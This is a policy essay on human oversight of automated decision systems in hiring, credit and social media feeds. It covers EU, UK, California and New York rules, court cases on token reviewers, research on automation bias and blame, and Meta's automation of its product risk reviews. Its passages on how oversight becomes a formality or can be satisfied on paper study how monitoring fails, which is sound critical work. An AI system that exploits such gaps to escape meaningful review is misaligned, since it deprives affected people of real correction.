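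One reason for the delay was that the EU's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for technical standards. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the Act, so a good standard on oversight could matter more than the general wording of Article 14. It could, for example, require companies to test reviewers with planted errors or compare decisions before and after review.

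The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the Act covers most systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an old ranking tool without an overseer, which gives employers a reason not to replace such tools.

### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

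Social media feeds come under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead. It gives users some choices and makes the largest platforms study their own risks, but it doesn't require anyone to review what a feed recommends.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain, in plain language, the main criteria their recommenders use and why some matter more than others. They don't have to publish the weights, so a user might learn that shares count for more than views but not how much more.

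If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, Article 27 also requires it to make the choice easy to reach. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one option that does not use profiling. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025 because Facebook and Instagram made that option hard to find and switched people back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app.

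The District Court of Amsterdam ruled for the group on 2 October. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the court's reasoning that asking people to choose "again and again" tires them out and infringes their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach and to keep a Dutch user's choice when the user moves around the app or closes it. Meta had told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It introduced them in about three, although roughly 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March 2026.

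The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order that month in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, charged at €100,000 per day of non-compliance. Meta did not contest the breach in this appeal but plans to do so in separate proceedings, and it has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order applies only in the Netherlands. According to Fabbri, as of July 2026 the European Commission had not explained what Article 27 requires of such controls in the rest of the EU.

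The European Commission has concentrated on Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including through recommender design, and to take effective measures against them. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover the platform's move to a recommender based on its Grok model. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke these rules. In July it reached a similar preliminary view of Meta and wanted the company to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

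Officials said the November finding about TikTok's rabbit holes was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The investigation concerns repeated videos about subjects such as sadness and body image, which may be harmless one at a time. A moderator who reviewed each video separately would have no reason to remove any of them.

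TikTok's risk assessment for 2025 shows how little a platform can establish by reviewing itself. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the assessment. TikTok uses software to space out similar videos that could be harmful in large numbers, but it does not disclose in the assessment how much repetition it allows. It rated the risk to users as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, and it based the lower rating partly on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Those removals can't show whether the spacing software works, because the software deals with videos that break no rule.

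All three findings are preliminary. TikTok and Meta can respond, and if the Commission confirms its view, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. This form of oversight is also slow. The Commission opened its Meta investigation in May 2024 and took almost 26 months to reach a preliminary finding on addictive design. Meta could retrain its recommenders many times in that period.

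Article 20 of the DSA lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, limit its visibility or suspend an account. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't leave them to software alone. The article does not cover viewers' objections to what the feed recommends.

A qualified reviewer still needs to know why the user disagrees. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not seem to let people add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Without that information, a reviewer with full power to restore a post may have no way to know that she should. For example, a post that quotes a slur to condemn it may look like abuse to someone who sees only the post.

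### When a token reviewer changes the legal position

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives employers more reason to add a reviewer in name only. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

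Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter selects all 900 and clicks "confirm". If that click makes the rejections human decisions, Article 22 no longer applies, and the applicants lose their right to have a person consider their case, even if the recruiter never looked at it.

European data protection authorities saw this problem early. Their 2018 guidelines require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and two rulings in 2023 dealt with the question in different ways.

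The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Had the court accepted SCHUFA's argument, people could have been left without an explanation of their score, because the bank would often be unable to give one and the agency would have no duty to.

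The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells scores for job applicants. If recruiters depend heavily on its scores, a human signature on each rejection may not be enough to avoid Article 22. It is unclear how heavily they would have to depend on them. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study came fairly close to that, mostly following even a severely biased AI, while staff in the Commission's experiment gave their AI little weight. The same software could therefore come under Article 22 at one employer and not at another, and neither employer would know without measuring how its recruiters use the scores.

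In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what Uber's human reviewers did. Uber had deactivated drivers after its software detected signs of fraud, and it argued that specialist staff made the final decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that the staff were qualified to assess the cases, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person.

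After the Uber ruling, companies benefit from saving each recommendation, the reviewer's reasons and the final decision, because these records can show that reviewers do more than approve what they are sent. If reviewers overturn almost nothing, though, the same records could help a driver's case. Neither court asked whether the reviewers made decisions more accurate, so a careful reviewer with poor judgment would probably satisfy both.

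Regulators can also enforce Article 22. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company owned by Glovo, €2.6 million for several breaches. Foodinho's software scored riders and gave those with high scores first choice of shifts. Riders had no proper way to contest the results or have a person review them.

### Three definitions of involvement

Lawmakers outside the EU have also tried to distinguish real reviewers from token ones in law. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. But the Act also makes automated decisions easier to justify, so British employers have less reason to falsely claim that a person made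 the decision. Companies may generally make automated decisions if they inform people and offer human review on request, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

California's definition is more exact. Its privacy rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas including jobs, loans and housing. A decision counts as human only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

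- She knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews that output along with any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision.

The recruiter who confirms 900 rejections at once would fail the second condition, as would one who reads only a score when the applicant's CV is available. Businesses whose systems fall under the rules must tell people about the systems, explain their use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

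An earlier draft also covered software whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped this after businesses objected, a change that matters a great deal for ranked lists. Wilson and colleagues' participants would probably have met California's definition, since they had the résumés and could choose anyone. Their choices still reflected the AI's bias, which supports the policy scholar Ben Green's argument that oversight rules rely on people to do things they often cannot. The earlier draft would have covered more cases of this kind of influence, but also many employers whose recruiters use software well.

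New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires statistical audits instead of a human reviewer. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates between groups, much as Kaya and Bogers did at Jobindex. This comparison can reveal a pattern that no recruiter would notice from one list, but it cannot correct the list, and the law does not require employers to stop using a tool with poor results.

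The city's rules cover a tool only if its output weighs heavily in the decision, such as when the employer relies on the score alone, counts it more than any other factor or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. An employer can decide that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several. Recruiters are poor judges of how much software influences them, so some employers may honestly reach the wrong conclusion.

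For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The compliance rate is unknown, because some employers may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs were exempt. Neither the researchers nor an applicant looking at the same websites could tell these cases from violations.

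The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement is stronger evidence of non-compliance. The city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The agency mostly waited for complaints, but an applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her wouldn't know to complain. People who tried to complain could also have trouble, because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

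The European rules could have similar problems if nobody looks for violations. National authorities will check most high-risk hiring systems. The EU's AI Office will supervise certain systems built into very large platforms and search engines, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Those authorities will be able to ask employers who their overseers are, but will need records of individual decisions to see what the overseers do.

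The table compares the rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Systems covered | What the human must be able to do | Whether anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems, including hiring software but not ordinary social media feeds | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Not yet for hiring; authorities can from 2 December 2027 |
| DSA, Article 20 | Platforms' decisions on posts and accounts | Supervise the outcome of complaints | The Commission and national regulators; preliminary finding against Meta in 2025 |
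| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | Recommenders on online platforms; a feed without profiling only on the largest | As a user, find and change the available options | The same regulators, and courts; Dutch order against Meta |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | The largest platforms and search engines | No specific task for a reviewer | The Commission; preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta in 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Intervene and reconsider the decision | Courts and data protection authorities, often after a complaint |
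| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Intervene when the person affected asks | The UK data protection regulator and courts |
| California privacy rules | Technology that replaces human decisions on jobs, loans and similar matters | To count as involved: interpret the output, review other information and change the decision | State privacy regulators; existing users have until 1 January 2027 |
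| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring tools whose output carries great weight | Nothing; an auditor tests the tool for bias | The city, but state auditors found many possible violations it had missed |

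## Why a reviewer can satisfy accountability without having control

An employer can appoint a reviewer for its hiring software in an afternoon, but showing that she catches the software's mistakes could take months, because someone first has to establish which recommendations were wrong. If regulators and the public ask only whether a human is involved, the employer has little reason to pay for that work. It can satisfy them with a reviewer who has little control, and she is the easiest person to blame if the software later harms someone.

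Nominal oversight could arise this way without anyone intending to deceive. But the account combines claims about what people demand, what operators supply and who takes the blame, and some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

### Presence costs less than proof

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green found that policymakers often appealed to human rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that oversight protects either.

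*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor could check for oversight: a checklist or an experiment. The checklist might cover whether the overseer has been trained, has been told about automation bias, and has a stop button. In the experiment, researchers would watch overseers at work and count the bad outputs they caught. This requires people with expertise in psychology, who might have to repeat the study whenever the software or the staff changed. A company could pass the checklist even if its oversight doesn't work. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

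Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at Oxford, gave an example on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast. A company gives its overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks a box to confirm that it has instructed her. To learn whether the instructions worked, it would have to test her with planted errors, and a precise result would require about 370 of them. At five minutes each, they would take 31 hours of her time, not counting the work of preparing them, whereas she could read the two sheets in ten minutes.

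### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that most people cannot do what oversight policies ask of them. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. The task is also awkward, since agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

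Some policies also contradict themselves. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. But Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence.

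Green's other objection is that oversight legitimizes bad software. When an agency doesn't trust an algorithm to work alone, it can add a human reviewer and deploy it anyway, even if the reviewer can't correct the faults that caused the distrust. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise. When critics raised concerns, the service described the same algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

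The claim about human ability is too broad. Meta's second reviewers overturned most of the removals they saw, and Jobindex's recruiters contacted a more balanced group than the software's top candidates. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But his main conclusion requires only that reviewers' success is too uncertain for an agency to assume.

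He therefore proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable, since some uses, such as facial recognition by police, may violate rights however accurate the software is. It would then consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions mostly by itself. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision depends heavily on individual circumstances, people should decide without it. In intermediate cases, people would also decide without the software unless evidence showed that it improved their decisions.

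Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted people and software to work together would have to test the combination, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. It would publish its reasons and the results, and a democratic body would have to approve them. Green modeled this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

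This would shift the question from whether a recruiter was careful enough to whether her employer should have bought the software, and it would hold the people who chose the software accountable. But a small agency might not be able to afford the tests, and what works in a laboratory may not work in a busy office. Green's default also favours human decisions that nobody has tested. In the European Commission's experiment, HR and banking staff who worked without AI chose no better than chance, so a fair test should measure existing human decisions too. City councils don't approve changes to video feeds, so a regulator would have to take that role for large platforms.

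### Reviewers with authority on paper

Operators sometimes appoint reviewers who have formal authority and little else. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which also describes the Ofqual grading case, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight and illustrates most of them with a real case. Two are about the technology, seven about how people and software interact, and three about how people behave.

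| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The software will hand over difficult cases | A symptom checker used in a British health service missed signs of heart attacks instead of referring the patients |
| Reviewers can override the software | Polish job advisers could change how an algorithm classified jobseekers, but some managers discouraged or banned it |
| Reviewers want to prevent harm | Staff on Australia's "Robodebt" scheme passed many wrong debt notices without proper checks, under targets that rewarded volume |

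In Poland and Australia, managers gave people an oversight role but made it hard to perform. That fits the mechanism, but it is weaker evidence that anyone created the role for show. The Polish managers feared scrutiny from above, and the Australian ones wanted more notices. The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failures, so they can't show how often oversight fails. None of them concerns a feed or a search engine.

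The EDPS briefing recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should presume that the decision is automated and protect people accordingly. This would weaken the incentive to add token reviewers, because an employer would gain nothing by adding a recruiter who clicks "confirm". The recommendation is advice, not a legal rule, and someone would still have to measure how heavily the staff rely on the system.

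### Whether a human presence wins trust

Laux said on the podcast that people tend to trust AI more when they hear that a human is in the loop. That would give operators another reason to include one. He warned that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

Studies differ on whether people view an AI system more favourably when humans are involved. In *Ties of Trust* (2025), people trusted an AI tool that analysed political speeches significantly more when they learned that humans were involved. Saying that the humans were data journalists didn't raise trust further, perhaps because participants doubted that anyone could judge politics objectively. But *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study that found no evidence that human oversight made a decision seem fairer, although being able to contest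 the decision did.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American students had done in a maths test. Participants chose whether to get each set of predictions from an algorithm or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the predictions unchanged, while others could adjust them.

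People who had to submit the algorithm's predictions unchanged chose to use it 66% of the time. Being able to adjust its predictions raised this by seven percentage points and raised participants' confidence in their answers from 41 to 48 out of 100. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were least likely to correct the largest errors.

These participants were the humans in the loop, so the experiment shows that people like to keep some control, not that they trust somebody else's oversight. The result still matters for employers who want staff to accept new software, because letting staff edit its recommendations may make the software more popular but the decisions worse. An employer who measures only how many people use the software will count that as a success.

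### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest the controls can be blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the person absorbs the blame, and this protects the reputation of the technology.

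One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tanks, and a substitute reading misled them. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. The press at the time blamed the operators for "human error", although other people had designed the control room and ignored the clogged pipe.

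The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in March 2018 is closer to AI oversight. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate five places where a human-in-the-loop setup can fail.

| Where the failure lies | What happened in the Uber crash |
|---|---|
| The machine | The software had no way to classify a pedestrian crossing outside a marked crossing |
| The workflow | The safety driver had nothing to do for 19 minutes, then got a warning 0.2 seconds before impact |
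| The interface | The set-up allowed her to watch a video while supervising the car |
| The human | She was looking down, allegedly at her phone |
| Outside circumstances | The law held her criminally responsible, and not the company |

The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but spent 4.1 of those seconds classifying what it had detected. The warning came too late for any driver to use. But the driver had started looking down six seconds before the crash and might have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road, so she can be partly to blame even if she receives too much of the blame.

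Green describes a clearer case from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators and disciplined two of them. By the chief's own account, the system his department had chosen to use was wrong 96% of the time.

None of these cases involves a recommender system. The harm from a feed is usually too diffuse to blame on one moderator, and raters are almost invisible to the public. Recruiters are at greater risk of being blamed, because a recruiter's name may be on the rejection.

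Reviewers' own sense of responsibility also depends on how much choice they appear to have. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left each person with six, four, two or one of the possible actions. People with one option made better decisions than the others because the AI had removed the wrong answers, but they felt less responsible when the drone crashed. They did not hold the developer more responsible instead.

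People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, yet people with a choice still felt more responsible than people without one. They had also made more mistakes in earlier rounds, which may have influenced their answers. Even so, the result suggests that an operator could make a reviewer feel answerable for an outcome by giving her two buttons, even if neither helps. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

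### Three ways to involve a person

Chiodo and colleagues also try to define more precisely how much control a person has. They use the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that can pause to query an outside source. Here the human is that source. The information the software starts with is $x$, and the human's way of answering is $f$.

- **Trivial monitoring.** The software produces a result $g(x)$, and the human can only let it through or stop it. A recruiter who can approve or block a finished shortlist is in this position.
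- **Endpoint action.** The software prepares something, $h(x)$, and the human's response to it, $f(h(x))$, is the final result. A recruiter who picks five people from a list of 100 is doing this.
- **Involved interaction.** The software asks several questions, and each can depend on the earlier answers. A recruiter might choose the criteria, look at some candidates, change the criteria and look again.

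In the last case, question $n+1$ depends on the starting information and on all the answers so far:

$$q_{n+1} = h(x, a_1, \dots, a_n), \qquad a_n = f(q_n)$$

A question gives a reviewer control only if the answer can change which results are possible. If a recruiter answers ten questions on a screen but the software doesn't use her answers, she is still only monitoring. An outsider can't tell from the screen whether the answers are used, and proving that they aren't may require a close analysis of the software.

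These categories describe what a person could change in principle, but the mathematics leaves out human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. In theory, the software could replace the questions with a single list of all these options and give the person the same power, but nobody could use the list. Involved interaction also has risks, since a long series of questions can tire people or let small biases accumulate. Chiodo and colleagues still prefer it for serious decisions because it gives a capable person the most influence.

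Asking the reviewer questions throughout the process also makes responsibility harder to assign. When she only approves the final result, everyone knows who approved it, but she may have no idea how the software reached it. The record shows much more about what went into the result if she answers 20 questions along the way, but it is then harder to say which answer, or which step by the software, caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

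"Unavoidable" may be too strong. An operator that recorded every question and answer could rerun the software with one answer changed and see whether the result changed. This would often show which answers mattered. It would work less well for early answers, because changing one could lead the software to ask new questions that nobody had answered.

When no single cause can be identified, liability doesn't have to fall on the last person involved. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about workers who developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease, so courts divided the liability by each employer's share of the exposure. An employer responsible for 40% of the exposure would pay 40% of the damages. It would be harder to assign percentages to a recruiter, her employer and a software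 company, but a rough division could be fairer than blaming the recruiter for everything.

### Meta's reviews of its own changes

Meta used to have reviewers with real power over its recommender systems. They assessed whether new features and changes to its algorithms might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content, and a change could not reach billions of users without their approval. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, based on internal company documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). The figure covers reviews of changes to Meta's products, not the moderation of posts.

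Some of these reviews existed because of outside pressure. In 2012 the company reached an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission over its handling of personal data, which made privacy reviews compulsory, according to current and former employees who spoke to NPR. Because the agreement concerned personal data, it may not have required the reviews of violent or false content.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

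Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Meta's Irish headquarters was to keep making decisions about products and data in the European Union.

The case for automating the reviews is reasonable. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work and that people can only do so much in a given time, though she wanted humans to check the systems. The old reviews also had flaws. One former employee said outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly found problems the company should have taken more seriously.

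The new process is flawed because the people who confirm compliance also want to launch the product. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they release products. Zvika Krieger, its former director of responsible innovation, said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

Audits may not make up for this. Suppose Meta automates 900 of 1,000 reviews, and the software wrongly treats five dangerous changes as low-risk. A random audit of 100 automated decisions would have about a 45% chance of including any of the five. If the audit came after launch, users would already have been exposed to those changes. Meta could learn more by having people assess a random sample of proposals before launch, without seeing the software's decisions.

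Meta's case doesn't fit the simplest version of the mechanism, in which an operator keeps reviewers on for show. These reviewers could block a launch, so they took up the company's time as well as its money, and Meta reduced their role. Token reviewers don't hold up launches, so an operator under pressure to move quickly has more reason to remove an effective reviewer than an ineffective one.

### What a named person can still offer

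A human reviewer may be worth having even if the reviewer doesn't make decisions more accurate. An applicant rejected by software may want someone to explain the decision, listen to her side and treat her as a person. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an American experiment in which people saw algorithmic decisions about hiring and work evaluation as less fair than human ones, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by a machine. For mechanical tasks such as scheduling, they judged algorithms and humans about equally fair.

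This is a good argument for a particular kind of human involvement. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the person using the system, and that the central question is whether the person affected can understand the decision, question it and help change it. There is some support for this in the study where contestability made decisions seem fairer but human oversight did not.

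A recruiter can offer these things only if she knows the reasons for a decision and has the authority to change it. If she has only a score, she can tell the applicant that it was low or, worse, make up a better-sounding reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar test to managers and concludes that naming a manager as responsible is not enough if that manager doesn't understand the system and can't change it.

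An appeal can also improve accuracy in a way that routine checking can't, because the applicant may have information that the software and the recruiter lack. She might point out that the software misread a career break or failed to recognise a foreign degree. Appeals can't replace a search for errors that affect everyone, because they help only people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it.

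Another defence of a weak duty to provide human review is that it may grow stronger. Once a law requires a reviewer, a court can examine what the reviewer did, as the Amsterdam judges did in the Uber drivers' case. Regulators can add standards, and reviewers can demand the time to meet them. Without the duty, there might be no reviewer whose work a driver or applicant could question.

But a weak duty can also make a stronger one harder to introduce. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can keep nominal oversight while losing the capacity to examine what their systems recommend. If recruiters spend five years approving summaries, few of them may know how to review applications carefully when a later law requires it. Lawmakers who accept a weak duty for now could reduce this risk by requiring employers to have recruiters assess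 some applications without the software.
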